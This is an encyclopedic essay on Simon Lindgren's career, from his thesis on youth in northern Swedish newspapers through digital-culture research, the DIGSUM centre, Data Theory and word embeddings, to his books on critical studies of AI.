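# Simon Lindgren: from the sociology of digital culture to critical studies of AI

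## Training in sociology and early work on digital culture, 2002 to 2013

Simon Lindgren (born 1974) is a Swedish sociologist who studies power and resistance in digital media and, more recently, in artificial intelligence. He is Professor of Sociology at Umeå University in northern Sweden. According to NordMedia Network's *Simon Lindgren, Professor*, he directs the university's Centre for Digital Social Research (DIGSUM) and is editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Digital Social Research*. His Umeå University staff page, *Simon Lindgren*, lists his methods as critical discourse approaches, computational text analysis and social network analysis. Before publishing two books on AI in 2023, he had spent two decades studying newspapers, youth culture and the internet.

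Much of Lindgren's writing draws on critical theory, a tradition of social thought that studies society in order to expose and change domination. It began with Karl Marx and the Frankfurt School of German philosophers and sociologists. One of its standard methods is what Theodor Adorno called immanent critique, which compares what a society does with the ideals it professes, instead of judging it by an outside standard. In *Twitter and Democracy*, Christian Fuchs explains the idea using Jürgen Habermas's work on public debate. Liberal societies promise everyone freedom of speech and assembly, but people without education or money can make little use of those freedoms, and large organisations dominate the places where opinion forms.

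Critical discourse analysis applies a similar suspicion to language, studying how texts shape what counts as true or normal and whose power that serves. Its sense of "discourse" comes from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who used the word for a settled way of talking about something that turns it into an object people can know about and control. For example, once journalists and officials routinely talk about "problem youth", people can count them, hire staff to work with them and write policy about them. The British linguist Norman Fairclough did much to turn this idea into a method for reading texts, and Lindgren began with that method.

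### Hope and decline in two northern newspapers

Lindgren took all his degrees in sociology at Umeå, finishing with a doctorate in 2002. His thesis, *Modernitetens markörer* ("Markers of Modernity"), deals with images of young people in two daily papers from Norrbotten, *Norrbottens-Kuriren* and *Norrländska Socialdemokraten*. Norrbotten lies on the Finnish border, far from the Swedish centre, and has a history of unemployment and cultural conflict. Lindgren made case studies of the 1930s, 1950s, 1970s and 1980s, and compared the articles from each decade with an account of what was happening in society at the time. He called the media "co-producers" of reality because he did not think the press invents it on its own.

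Lindgren borrowed the concept of moral panic from the British sociologist Stanley Cohen. In a moral panic, the media dramatise a group or habit as a threat, which makes measures against it seem necessary. Every decade in the study had one. In the 1930s it was about dance halls, which writers linked to drunkenness and sexual licence. In the 1950s it was about comics, American films and permissive upbringing, the last of which was blamed for alcoholism, traffic accidents and even sexual murders. In the 1970s it was about drugs, crime and disorderly classrooms, and the young were portrayed more as victims of society than as people who acted for themselves. In the 1980s it was about violent videos.

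But the same newspapers also praised the young. In the 1930s they described dutiful teenagers who joined the scouts, the temperance movement and the sports club. In the 1950s one newspaper asked whether there had ever been a healthier generation. Even the gloomy coverage of the 1970s proposed youth centres and drug-free dances as remedies, and by the 1980s the message was that nobody should blame the young.

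Lindgren explained this double view of youth partly by arguing that adults place their hopes and fears on young people because they represent the future. Drawing on the historian of ideas Sven-Eric Liedman, he also argued that modernity itself is divided between a "hard" side of reason and progress and a "soft", romantic side that criticises the first. He used the sociologist Karl Mannheim's work on generations to explain how each clash between old and young grows out of earlier clashes but is also unique to its time. The thesis concludes that the divided picture of youth mirrors "an ambivalent attitude to an ambivalent modernity".

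Mats Trondman, a Swedish sociologist who reviewed the thesis in the journal *Sociologisk Forskning* in 2002, thought its real strengths were this staged analysis and the newspaper material. He called the book a must for researchers on youth and media. But he objected that Lindgren insisted on reading texts in their historical setting without a worked-out method for establishing that setting. The background sections were uneven, and Trondman found it hard to tell what was supposed to explain what. He also suspected that much of the "context" came from media texts too, which would make the argument circular. And Norrbotten, whose particular road to modernity Lindgren had promised to follow, had more or less disappeared by the final chapter. These are serious complaints, because without an independent account of the setting, the study can only show patterns in newspaper articles. Trondman agreed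 that text and context belong together, and acknowledged that it is much easier to say this than to show how.

### From youth culture to the internet

Lindgren stayed in Umeå as a senior lecturer from 2002 to 2009. Umeå University (2010), a booklet for the university's annual ceremony, lists his Swedish books of these years. He published *Populärkultur* ("Popular Culture") in 2005 and *Sociologi 2.0* in 2007, the year he became docent, a Swedish academic rank between doctor and professor. He edited *Ungdomskulturer* ("Youth Cultures") in 2009. In 2010 he co-wrote an introduction to social-science analysis with Mikael Hjerm and a study of "ideal victims" with Ragnar Lundström. The booklet gives 1 December 2009 as the date he became professor.

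By then the internet had become his main subject. The booklet describes research on what happens when the line between media producers and consumers blurs, with blogs, Facebook, YouTube, Wikipedia and open-source software as examples. It is hopeful in tone, describing interactive and collaborative use of the net as undermining power relations that used to dominate. Lindgren had three projects at the time, on net pirates, on YouTube as an arena for youth culture, and on the net as a source of support for women whose partners had abused them. His first major book in English drew on the piracy and YouTube projects.

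### *New Noise* and the "third way"

In *New Noise*, Lindgren (2013) wrote about online subcultures on the border between popular culture and politics. The first heading in the opening chapter, "The Double Trap", is "Beyond Technophilia and Technophobia".

In *My foreword to 'New Noise' by Simon Lindgren*, dated August 2012, the British media scholar David Gauntlett started from a complaint that John Fiske made in 1989. Fiske thought that scholars of popular culture either ignored power and so felt free to be nice about their subject, or took power seriously and felt obliged to condemn it, and that both groups became predictable. He wanted a third direction, which would weigh the power of media systems against the power of ordinary people, and Gauntlett thought that Lindgren had found it. Gauntlett compared the approach with the theory of structuration, in which the sociologist Anthony Giddens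 tried to connect large institutions with everyday conduct. In this theory, institutions set the conditions under which people act, those actions add up over time and change the institutions, and the changed institutions alter what people think possible. *New Noise* describes roughly this loop, with media companies and platforms on one side and users on the other.

Lindgren's middle position has some substance because he insists that the dispute between optimists and pessimists is empirical and has to be settled case by case, by looking at what people do online. To do this, he needed a way to study far more text than he could read.

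### How Connected Concept Analysis works

Connected Concept Analysis is the text-mining method Lindgren uses in *New Noise*, and it joins counting to interpretation. Lindgren (2016), in *Introducing Connected Concept Analysis*, later gave it an article of its own, where he explained that he wanted to bring the sensitivity of discourse analysis to very large collections without reducing the texts to numbers. The clearest short example from the period of the book is Lindgren (2013), in *The Potential and Limitations of Twitter Activism*, on the first 24 hours of the Libyan uprising of February 2011. The case overlaps with chapter 5 of *New Noise*, where one heading, "Oh Media! Where Are You?", repeats a protesters' chant from a tweet in the article. The procedure goes like this:

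1. Collect the texts and decide what to leave out. Lindgren took one day of tweets with the hashtag #feb17. He dropped plain retweets and messages that addressed nobody, which left 1,897.
2. Count the words. A program called Textometrica, which Lindgren produced with Fredrik Palm, helps to find the terms that recur.
3. Build concepts by hand. The researcher goes back to the texts, looks at how people use the frequent words, and groups those that belong together. Place names, for instance, go into a concept called "North African cities". The 2016 article calls this constant comparative coding: the coder keeps comparing new passages with earlier ones and adjusts the categories on the way.
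4. Connect the concepts. Software draws a network in which lines join concepts that tend to occur together.
5. Read again. The researcher returns to the tweets behind each cluster on the map and gives the cluster a name.

Lindgren found three themes in the Libyan material. Some tweeters called on the world's media to pay attention (29 percent of the flow in the network), others reported from the streets (37 percent), and others exchanged advice on filming, uploading and hiding evidence (32 percent).

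The idea behind the map comes from the political theorists Ernesto Laclau and Chantal Mouffe, who argued that a word gets its meaning from its links to other words, above all to a few key words, or "nodal points", around which the rest are arranged. Lindgren admitted that he had to simplify their theory a good deal to make it fit a diagram. The map depends mostly on the third step, which is also the step a sceptic would question, because a different coder might have made different groups and got a different map. The Libyan article reports no test of this. In a conference abstract on the Oxford Internet Institute's blog, Lindgren called the subjective element in such work unavoidable and presented the method as a way of keeping it.

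In the same article, Lindgren also mapped who wrote to whom. When he counted all of an account's ties, the centre of the network consisted of 14 accounts: a group of activists, most of them apparently outside Libya, and a group around broadcasters such as Al Jazeera, CNN and the BBC. Together they accounted for only 14 percent of the ties. The result changed when he separated incoming from outgoing messages. He classed an account as a receiver if at least 75 percent of its traffic was incoming, and as a sender if no more than 25 percent was. Governments and news organisations were mostly receivers and seldom answered the people who wrote to them. Activists dominated among the senders and in the balanced core between the two.

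Lindgren wrote that "there are of course no social media revolutions". He pointed out that simultaneous uprisings also shook Tunisia, Egypt and Libya in 1919, when the news that inspired them travelled by telegraph. He cited Adorno and Max Horkheimer, who had argued in the 1940s that talk of the liberating power of radio and film served the profits of media companies. He also conceded that activist tweets do not by themselves show any effect on society. Trondman had made a similar point about the newspapers eleven years earlier, but this time Lindgren raised it himself.

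### Hashtags, subtitles, comments and pirates

Chapter 4 of *New Noise* grew out of a 2011 article that Lindgren wrote with Lundström. According to Gauntlett, Lindgren argues in the chapter that a Twitter hashtag can work as a "virtual settlement", a term from the internet researcher Quentin Jones. A virtual settlement needs some interaction, a variety of people, a shared public space and lasting membership. A hashtag has no owner or written rules and lasts only as long as people use it, but its users tend to develop and follow norms.

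Fuchs, whose Marxism Gauntlett had named as one side of the old divide, was more skeptical. He quoted Lindgren and Lundström's view that Twitter and the internet have "a particularly strong potential" as a space for politics outside governments, parliaments and parties, and asked how large that potential was. He collected 985,667 #wikileaks tweets from the end of 2010. Just over half were retweets, and 23 percent were comments on somebody else's post. In the first hour of tweets, he found 110 that mentioned another user, but only one exchange in which that user replied.

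The criticism has force, even though one hour is a small sample and people can share norms without holding conversations. In the Libyan study, Lindgren excluded retweets and unaddressed messages before he began, so much of the one-way traffic that Fuchs counted could never have appeared on Lindgren's map. Keeping only addressed messages tends to make Twitter look more like a conversation than it is.

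The subtitle makers in chapter 6 are a better example of a lasting community. They write and share subtitle files for pirated films and television series, and Lindgren also described them in a journal article, *Sub\*culture* (2013). He gathered 13,366 posts from two forums and mapped them with an earlier version of his method. Much of the discussion was generous. Someone whose player garbled Korean letters got several suggestions, and a French speaker who reported a spelling mistake in some software immediately became its official French translator. But regulars also enforced the forums' rules, somewhat angrily. They attacked machine-translated subtitles as a waste of everyone's time, told newcomers to "read the damn rules", and locked threads that broke the rules on requests.

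Lindgren then looked at who wrote the posts in one section of a forum, which had 656 users and 3,553 posts. Seventy percent of the users had posted once. He reports that the most active 1 percent wrote a quarter of all posts, but this does not fit his other figures. He gives a maximum of 85 posts per user, so the top seven users could have written at most about 17 percent. Either way, a few users wrote a disproportionate share. Some of the busiest users coordinated the work by keeping track of who was translating which film, and others served as experts who answered technical questions. Lindgren interpreted this activity as "rival generosity", a phrase from Alf Rehn's study of software pirates, in which people compete for honour by giving things away. Following the sociologist Georg Simmel, he argued that conflict and cooperation together make a group, so the bad temper did not mean that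 the community was failing.

In the YouTube chapter, Lindgren finds that commenters who react to a video as individual consumers are often casually hostile and offer little more than a thumb up or down. The tone is much friendlier under tutorial videos, where some people are trying to learn something and others want to help them. He argues that a shared project binds strangers together, which pleased Gauntlett, who had argued the same in a book of his own. This explanation is plausible, but the two kinds of video may also attract different people, and one cannot separate that from the effect of the project using comments alone. Chapter 8 is also about YouTube and returns to a theme of the thesis, under the headings "YouTube Shootings: A Media Panic?" and "Disrupting the Panic".

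Chapter 9 is based on interviews with film pirates and draws on an article Lindgren wrote with Jessica Linde. The pirates saw themselves as political actors. They detested Hollywood's commercial system and expressed this by sharing and watching illegal copies of its films. Gauntlett's foreword is otherwise full of praise, but he found it "a bit odd" to fight a hated culture by consuming its products. If the aim is an alternative to mainstream entertainment, sharing copies of mainstream films does nothing to create one.

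Gauntlett's reservation deserves more notice than his compliments, because he was an invited contributor who had known Lindgren for some years and independent reviews of *New Noise* are hard to find. Pirates could reply that their target is the way Hollywood sells films, and that watching without paying is a refusal to take part in it. That is true only of pirates who would otherwise have paid, and their refusal does not weaken Hollywood's influence over what people watch.

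## The DIGSUM centre and a method for digital data, up to 2020

In 2015, Umeå University's vice-chancellor set up DIGSUM, the centre that Lindgren directs. The university's *Instruktion för DIGSUM (Centrum för digital samhällsforskning)* (2019) describes it as a "work unit" from 2016 to 2019 and a formal centre from 1 January 2020. The instruction also fixed its English name, Centre for Digital Social Research. The university had called it a research centre since at least 2017, but the address of its web page still contains "digital social research unit", probably an earlier English name.

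Lindgren was running DIGSUM by 2020, but the university does not credit him or any other researcher with founding it. The vice-chancellor created the unit, and the sociology department, where Lindgren works, later applied to turn it into a centre. By contrast, the university names the professors Jonny Holmström and Rikard Lindgren as founders of another centre, the Swedish Center for Digital Innovation (Umeå University, 2022).

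The dean of social sciences, Ruth Mannelqvist, approved the instruction on 21 October 2019. It makes DIGSUM responsible for coordinating and developing research on digital questions, including AI, across the faculty, along with some teaching. The centre has no employees, so its researchers hold posts in ordinary departments, and outside grants fund the work. The sociology department sets aside working time for the director, normally without extra pay. The head of that department appoints the director after consulting the dean, usually for four years, and the director must be evaluated before a second term.

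The director runs the centre day to day and manages its money within the budget, but a steering group of nine sets its goals and work plan. The group has a chair, four researchers, two doctoral students, one member from another faculty and one from outside the university. The director attends and may speak, but is not a member and has no vote. The post still carries influence, because the director prepares the meetings and presents most of the business.

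DIGSUM held its first one-day conference on 30 May 2017. Umeå University's *DIGSUM-day* (2017) lists presentations from groups in digital law, feminist technoscience, digital innovation, interaction and design, digital sociology and social work, and two kinds of research on teaching. Umeå University's *Centre for Digital Social Research* lists six current groups: AI and society, Design Informatics, Digital Sociology, Education in a digital world, Mental health and the digital realm, and the Swedish Center for Digital Innovation. Law and gender studies no longer have their own groups, but both remain among the centre's nine disciplines, alongside sociology, informatics, education, political science, economics, psychology and social work.

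### The *Journal of Digital Social Research*

Participants at the 2017 conference also planned an interdisciplinary journal. The *Journal of Digital Social Research* appeared in 2019, with DIGSUM as publisher and Lindgren as editor-in-chief. In a 2020 interview with NordMedia Network, *A New Nordic Journal With a “No-Bullshit” Open Access Model*, Lindgren said that existing journals were often too specialised, and that many belonged to companies that "earn money from the work of academics". The new journal would take papers that might otherwise go to journals of computer science, philosophy, business or law. It is free for both readers and authors, and articles can be any length, provided they are no longer than necessary.

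The "no-bullshit" label is mostly fair. The journal's licence lets anyone copy and share an article, but it prohibits commercial use and sharing adapted versions. This makes it less open than the plain attribution licence that more than half of the journals in the main open-access directory use.

Fuchs, who had doubted Lindgren and Lundström's hopes for Twitter, joined the journal's editorial board and wrote for the first issue. In *What is Critical Digital Social Research?*, Fuchs (2019) listed free access for readers and authors as one of the field's foundations, alongside critical methods and critical theory. The journal's scope has remained broad. A 2025 issue, which still lists Lindgren as editor-in-chief, includes articles on social workers' Facebook groups, data about the killing of women, the far right on social media and the philosophy of personhood.

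### A textbook in three editions

Sage published Lindgren's textbook *Digital Media & Society* in 2017 and a second edition in 2022. A reviewer in *The Book Review India* wrote that the second edition focuses particularly on politics and power relations, and moved it to the "reference" section of the bookshelf after finishing it.

The third edition came out in spring 2025. In a post that April, Lindgren wrote that it added material on radicalisation and hate as forms of "non-progressive digital activism", on disinformation and propaganda after the pandemic, and on generative AI, including language models and deepfakes, as well as more learning aids for students. The section on radicalisation and hate is the most significant addition. Lindgren's earlier research on activism had dealt largely with people resisting governments or media companies, and the university's 2010 booklet had expressed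 hope about what online collaboration would do to established power. Racist campaigns also depend on volunteers who collaborate online, so a theory of digital participation has to account for them.

### Why data need theory

*Hacking Social Science for the Age of Datafication* (Lindgren, 2019), published in the journal's first issue, set out the case for a book that Lindgren published the following year. In the article, he opposed the journalist Chris Anderson's 2008 claim in *Wired* that scientists with enough data could do without theory. "Datafication" means the growing conversion of everyday life into data, through phones, payment cards, social media and much else. Lindgren welcomed the new data but thought that social scientists were learning the wrong lesson from the people who process it.

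His first argument was that raw data do not exist. Following the sociologist Deborah Lupton, he pointed out that somebody has to decide what to record, how to sort it and what to leave out, so every dataset contains judgements before the analysis begins. He also complained that data scientists tend to study whatever they have data about, whether or not the question matters.

He then defended old theories against the suspicion that the internet had made them obsolete. David Lazer and colleagues, who outlined the field of computational social science in 2009, had warned that existing theories rested mostly on one-off "snapshots" and might not fit continuous records of how people interact. Lindgren replied that social theories are about social life and not about a particular kind of data. He relied on Georg Simmel, whom he had also used to explain the quarrelsome subtitle makers. Simmel held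 that the same forms, such as competition, imitation and subordination, recur in groups that otherwise have nothing in common, which would mean that a theory of rivalry from the 1890s may still explain how people behave in a Reddit thread.

The argument about raw data is sound. It shows that people interpret data at every stage, but Lindgren also needs to show that sociological theory is the best way to interpret them. A data scientist could answer that a model is trustworthy if it predicts what people do next, whether or not it draws on Simmel. Lindgren would presumably reply with Max Weber's "interpretive sociology", which aims to understand what actions mean to the people who perform them. A model can predict that someone will share a post, but the prediction doesn't show whether that person meant it as praise or as a joke. However, a theory general enough to fit any group is hard to disprove,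 since anyone who looks for competition in a forum will find some.

Lindgren proposed to overcome the split between quantitative and interpretive researchers by "hacking", his term for using existing tools in ways their makers did not intend. He thought researchers should be free to combine theories and methods that textbooks keep apart. He took encouragement from the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who thought that science advances by breaking methodological rules. Lindgren answered the worry that this would allow any method at all by saying that researchers must "trust in our own ability to think in structured ways". This is a weak safeguard, because readers of a study need some way to check that its author did so.

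In *Data Theory*, Lindgren (2020) developed the programme at book length. The opening chapter repeats much of the article, and an apparent error in it illustrates the article's warning about numbers. The chapter puts the ancient Library of Alexandria at 1,200 million terabytes, which would be more than two million gigabytes per scroll if the library had half a million scrolls. The figure is an estimate of all the data in the modern world, which Lindgren seems to have mistakenly applied to the library.

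Rantasila reviewed the book in the Finnish journal *Media & viestintä* in 2022, under the title *Yhteiskunnallisen teorian ja monimenetelmällisyyden puolustus* ("In defence of social theory and mixed methods"). She describes chapters on the classics followed by three case studies, each of which pairs a body of theory with a large dataset. Lindgren analyses more than a million tweets about climate change with actor-network theory, which traces how people, things and ideas act on one another. He studies every post on Reddit from 2018 with Laclau and Mouffe's discourse theory and some ideas from the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. He uses Pierre Bourdieu's theory to study tweets about Sweden's 2018 election. In each case, he first analyses the data computationally and then uses theory to place the results in their social setting.

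### Discourse theory and word embeddings

A year of Reddit contains more text than anyone can read. The literary scholar Franco Moretti coined the term "distant reading" for using computation to find patterns in many texts instead of reading each one. Irony, allusion and the course of an argument are easy to miss this way. In *Spaces of Meaning*, Gavin, Jennings and colleagues instead recommend using word statistics to help scholars read closely. Lindgren's procedure has elements of both approaches, because he starts with the whole collection and interprets it afterwards.

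For the Reddit chapter, he used Word2vec, a program that produces word embeddings. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. Word2vec starts with random numbers, often a few hundred for each word. It then moves through the text a few words at a time, uses the current numbers to predict which words appear near each other, and adjusts the numbers slightly when a prediction is wrong. After many millions of adjustments, "doctor" and "nurse" have similar numbers because they occur in similar sentences, even though the program has no definitions of either word.

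This resembles Laclau and Mouffe's account of meaning, which Lindgren had already used for his concept maps. In some political language, for example, "freedom" is a nodal point, a key word that gives "tax", "school" and "speech" a particular slant. The theory translates into work with an embedding roughly like this:

| In discourse theory | With a word embedding |
|---|---|
| A word gets its meaning from its relations to other words. | A word gets its numbers from the words that appear around it. |
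| A nodal point organises the meanings of the words around it. | The researcher chooses a likely nodal point and lists the words with the most similar numbers. |
| A floating signifier is a word that rival groups compete to define. | The researcher trains a separate embedding on each group's texts and compares the word's neighbours. |
| A group defines itself against an opponent. | Nothing corresponds directly, because opposites often have similar numbers. |

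Other researchers have combined the same theory with different software. *Discourse Analysis of Covid-19 in Persian Twitter Social Networks Using Graph Mining* (2021) uses it with network analysis to look for central signifiers and for smaller networks of words that belong to several of them. This is closer to Connected Concept Analysis, in which Lindgren had grouped words by hand. With an embedding, the program groups the words, and the researcher uses judgement in choosing the texts, settings and words to look up.

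Word2vec fits the theory poorly in one respect. Laclau and Mouffe insisted that meaning never settles completely, because there are always other ways to use a word and people keep fighting over it. Word2vec gives each word a single list of numbers that averages its uses across the collection. If gamers, nurses and white nationalists all write "community" on Reddit, an embedding trained on the whole site blends their meanings. Researchers can see the conflict that interested Laclau and Mouffe only by dividing the material by group or period and comparing the results.

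### What closeness can show about ideology

Researchers usually measure how similar two embeddings are by cosine similarity. This method treats each list of numbers as an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. To calculate it, one multiplies the matching numbers, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the arrows' lengths.

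In an invented example with two numbers per word instead of hundreds, labour is (0.9, 0.2), capital is (0.8, 0.3) and fairness is (0.1, 0.9). For labour and capital, the products add up to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. The length of an arrow is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, which is about 0.922 for labour and 0.854 for capital. Their similarity is 0.78 / (0.922 × 0.854), or about 0.99. For labour and fairness, the products add up to 0.27. Fairness has a length of about 0.906, so the similarity is 0.27 / (0.922 × 0.906), or about 0.32.

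Suppose these numbers came from a forum for investors. Its users would seem to write about labour in much the same way as capital, perhaps as a cost or as something a business needs, and seldom in connection with fairness. A critical reader might see this as ideology, meaning taken-for-granted ideas that make existing power relations seem natural. If people treat wages only as a price, they don't ask whether wages are just. No single post would reveal this habit, because it is a pattern across thousands of posts, which embeddings are good at finding.

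But a forum of Marxists could produce the same 0.99, because they would also write about labour and capital in the same sentences, as enemies. Somebody has to read the posts to find out whether a forum presents the two as partners or enemies. A low similarity is ambiguous as well, since people who think their pay is unfair may complain about being ripped off and never use the word "fairness". Nor does closeness show who benefits from a way of talking, or whether readers come to believe it.

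*Associations Measured = Stereotypes Conveyed?* raises a similar doubt about the use of embeddings to study stereotypes. It argues that nobody has properly demonstrated that such measures capture the meanings they are supposed to capture, and proposes survey experiments as a test. This is a problem for any claim about ideology that rests on an embedding alone. Lindgren's two-stage procedure avoids the most serious part of the problem because he does not treat the computed result as the answer. But a researcher who already has a theory of ideology can usually find some pattern in a word's neighbours that fits it. The interpretation would be more convincing if the researcher wrote down beforehand which pattern would count against it.

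### Online politics, and how far a theory will stretch

Lindgren's empirical work in these years covers many kinds of politics. Umeå University's *Publications* lists a legal analysis of how people write about Roma on Twitter, written with Therese Enarsson, and an article with Coppélie Cocq on indigenous discourse in social media. With Samuel Merrill, a colleague at DIGSUM, Lindgren studied how activists remember Silvio Meier, an anti-fascist whom neo-Nazis killed in Berlin in 1992. They followed this remembrance across several platforms and were interested in its rhythms. Activists have marched in Meier's memory every November, so a single day of tweets, like the one Lindgren had collected on Libya, could not have shown how the commemoration fades and returns.

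In his analysis of the 2018 election in *Data Theory*, Lindgren tried to measure a theory directly. Bourdieu used the term "symbolic capital" for prestige that works as power because other people recognise it, such as a professor's title or a politician's good name. According to Rantasila, Lindgren converted this concept, and Bourdieu's concept of social practice, into values he could measure in the Twitter data. Platform data are useful for this purpose because they record a great deal of public recognition, but they record contempt in much the same way, since people also share and reply to posts to mock them. Symbolic capital also depends on who gives the recognition, and a plain count gives an editor and an anonymous account equal weight.

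Lindgren anticipated the complaint that such conversions lose the subtleties of a theory. He thought social scientists worry too much about applying theories "correctly", and called for an "open source" attitude, in which a researcher asks what a theory can do for the study. He conceded that this is a "brutal" way to treat theories, and that scholars need to discuss how far they can stretch one before it stops explaining anything. The Bourdieu chapter is a good test of that limit, because if symbolic capital comes to mean only attention on Twitter, the term explains no more than the older word "popularity".

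Rantasila sided with Lindgren in this dispute and warmly recommended the book, especially the seventh chapter, which sets out a research process she thought would suit any methods course. Her objections were more practical. Readers who already know a theory or method may find the detailed explanations numbing, and some of the diagrams are hard to make out in small black-and-white print. She also suspected that critical media scholars would find it obvious that data are never raw, and that enthusiasts for computation might find the book defensive. *Data Theory* is also not a manual, so anyone who wants to carry out this kind of analysis will have to learn the technique elsewhere. That limits its effect on the interpretive sociologists Lindgren most wanted to persuade, because they are the readers least likely to know how to train an embedding.

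## The move to artificial intelligence, 2020 to 2023

In November 2020, the year *Data Theory* came out, Lindgren's journal published a special issue on AI, *Unpacking the Algorithm*. He wrote the introduction with Jonny Holmström, a co-founder of the Swedish Center for Digital Innovation. In *A Social Science Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*, the two complained that the people who study AI are mostly the people who build it, a point they took from Iyad Rahwan and colleagues. Builders want to know whether a system does what they intended, so they tend to study whether AI is efficient or responsible and pay less attention to the society around it. Lindgren and Holmström also blamed their fellow social scientists, who had been slow to take up AI, and said that people with no grounding in social science had begun to answer the social questions themselves.

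Lindgren and Holmström's first example of a political technology is a set of bridges. According to a well-known 1980 essay by Langdon Winner, the planner Robert Moses gave New York's parkways overpasses that discouraged buses, so white car owners could drive out for recreation while poorer people and racial minorities, who depended on buses, could not. The example is awkward because the source they cite for it is a 1999 article by Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper, who count the story among "urban legends" in their title. But their general point does not depend on this story, and they also cite Virginia Eubanks, Safiya Noble and Cathy O'Neil, who documented discrimination by actual computer systems.

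They wanted social scientists to study how people and machines communicate in everyday settings, and how the hopes, fears and metaphors in talk about AI influence what people use it for. They also wanted researchers to keep asking how the flood of data changes their own methods, a theme familiar from *Data Theory*. Their most contentious proposal was to treat AI systems as social actors on equal terms with humans. This comes from actor-network theory, particularly Bruno Latour's idea of delegation, in which engineers hand a human task over to a device. Latour's best-known example is a mechanical door-closer, which does a porter's job but affects people in ways a porter would not, because anyone too small or frail to push against the spring struggles to open the door.

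Lindgren and Holmström called the whole programme a "truly social science of AI". It would go "far past issues of mere usability, fairness, and responsibility" and ask questions that are not framed in the technology's own terms. They accepted that some social research can help engineers improve their systems, but thought knowledge about power and inequality is worth having even when no engineer can use it.

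### Grants and colleagues

The Wallenberg family's foundations provided most of the money for this turn. In January 2021, *SEK 12 million for two AI projects at Umeå University* (Bergvall, 2021) reported that Lindgren would receive SEK 6 million over five years for a project called "Cyborg politics". The project was about political bots, which are software-run accounts that campaigns, governments and activists use to drown out debate with spam, inflate follower numbers or fake a grassroots movement. According to Umeå University's *Cyborg Politics*, earlier research had been either mostly theoretical or narrowly technical, and much of the technical work had focused on counting and detecting bots. Lindgren planned to study what bots write, whom they are connected to, how society reacts to them and what can be done about them. The project also bears on his earlier map of which accounts wrote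 to which during the Libyan uprising, because such a map is harder to interpret if some of the accounts are programs.

The grant was part of WASP-HS, a national programme for research on AI in the humanities and social sciences. The Marianne and Marcus Wallenberg Foundation's *12 humanities and social science projects in AI and autonomous systems receive funding* gives the programme's budget as SEK 660 million for 2019 to 2028. The parallel technical programme, WASP, is worth SEK 5.5 billion, about eight times as much. Umeå University coordinates WASP-HS, and Virginia Dignum, a professor of computing science there, directed it when Lindgren won his grant. (Helena Lindgren, the computer scientist who later became the programme's co-director, is a different person.) Lindgren argues that nobody can understand AI apart from the money behind it, so it is fair to note that his critique and the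 country's largest private investment in building AI have related funders. His writing on the technology industry shows no sign of being restrained by this.

DIGSUM also has a research group on the subject. Umeå University's *AI and Society* explains that organisations introduce most AI systems with little thought for social consequences and few ways of holding anyone to account. The group wants to help make future systems "more sensitive to the complex social domains where they are used". This aim is more practical than that of the 2020 article, and closer to the kind of research that Lindgren and Holmström wanted to move beyond. Lindgren has continued to do both kinds of research.

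### A handbook for critical AI studies

Critical AI studies treats AI as an object of social and political critique, not only as a technology to improve. Lindgren was the sole editor of the field's largest reference work, the *Handbook of Critical Studies of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which has 76 chapters by 127 authors and more than 900 pages. Many contributors came from circles he already worked in. Amanda Lagerkvist and Ana Pop Stefanija had written for the 2020 special issue, Anna Foka and André Holzapfel had won WASP-HS grants in the same round as he did, and Samuel Merrill and Coppélie Cocq had co-written work with him.

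The book begins with theory, then covers public images of AI, political economy, ethics and regulation, discrimination, and areas such as policing, health care and education. The part on politics and activism has five chapters, the fewest of any part, and none of their titles mentions a union or a protest movement. This is surprising because Lindgren, the editor, had studied resistance for twenty years.

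Jürgen Rudolph (2024), who reviewed the book for the *Journal of Applied Learning & Teaching*, quotes at length from Lindgren's introduction. Lindgren starts from Kate Crawford's remark that AI is "neither artificial nor intelligent", which refers to the minerals, energy and human labour it depends on. He then describes AI as an "empty signifier". In Laclau's discourse theory, this is a word that can unite people with different aims because it has so little fixed content. A hospital manager, an arms manufacturer and a start-up founder can all announce that they are "investing in AI" and mean different things. Lindgren therefore treats the term as part of what needs explaining, along with the marketing, conferences and news reports that repeat it. The risk for the field is that its own subject becomes just as vague. A finding about software that grades loan applicants may not hold for a chatbot,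 even though both are called AI.

Lindgren wrote another chapter, *Beyond AI Solutionism*, with Dignum. "Solutionism" is the belief that every social problem has a technical fix. Umeå University's abstract for a talk with the same title criticizes the idea that AI can fix anything from unfair credit checks to racism and sexism if people build it correctly and deal with the side effects. Dignum is best known for work on "responsible AI", one of the frames that Lindgren considers too narrow. Rudolph reports that the introduction also deals with this tension. Critical scholars may well find "ethical AI" and "responsible AI" insufficiently critical, but Lindgren thinks that improving AI ethics is necessary, and harder than merely attacking it.

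Rudolph recommended the handbook "highly and unreservedly", but he also listed several faults. ChatGPT appears only once in the index. Of the 127 authors, 123 work in Western countries, two in South Africa, one in Japan and one in India. None work in China, which is indexed for a single page. Some chapters are needlessly hard to read, and the hardback costs £310.

The first gap is excusable because academic books take time to publish and OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November 2022. The neglect of China matters more. Much of the handbook explains AI in terms of capitalism and American technology companies, and China would have been the obvious place to test that explanation because the state directs so much of the industry there.

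### From assemblage to "AI in the loop"

Polity published *Critical Theory of AI* (Lindgren, 2023) on 27 October 2023. It is a much shorter book, of about 200 pages, in which Lindgren makes the argument in his own voice. Its eight chapters begin with critical theory and end with "AI in the loop". In *Algorithmic capitalism* (2023), the Danish reviewer Ove Christensen gives the most detailed account of the argument.

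Lindgren first defines AI as an "assemblage", a term that social theorists took from Deleuze and Guattari. An assemblage is a collection of unlike things that together have effects none of them has alone. Latour's standard example is a man with a gun, who differs from a man and a gun taken separately because each changes what the other can do. The parts of AI include software, data, companies, laws, workers, buildings, scientific theories and moral ideas. Lindgren connects this with Foucault's "dispositif", or apparatus, a similarly mixed collection of institutions and knowledge through which power operates. One therefore cannot judge an AI system by examining the software alone, because the same face-recognition program belongs to a different assemblage in a phone than in a police station.

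The definition makes it difficult to say what AI causes, because it treats most of the possible causes, including laws, buildings and morality, as part of AI. Lindgren uses political economy to decide which connections matter. Technology "is not an autonomous force", he writes, and those who own and pay for it have the most influence over what it becomes.

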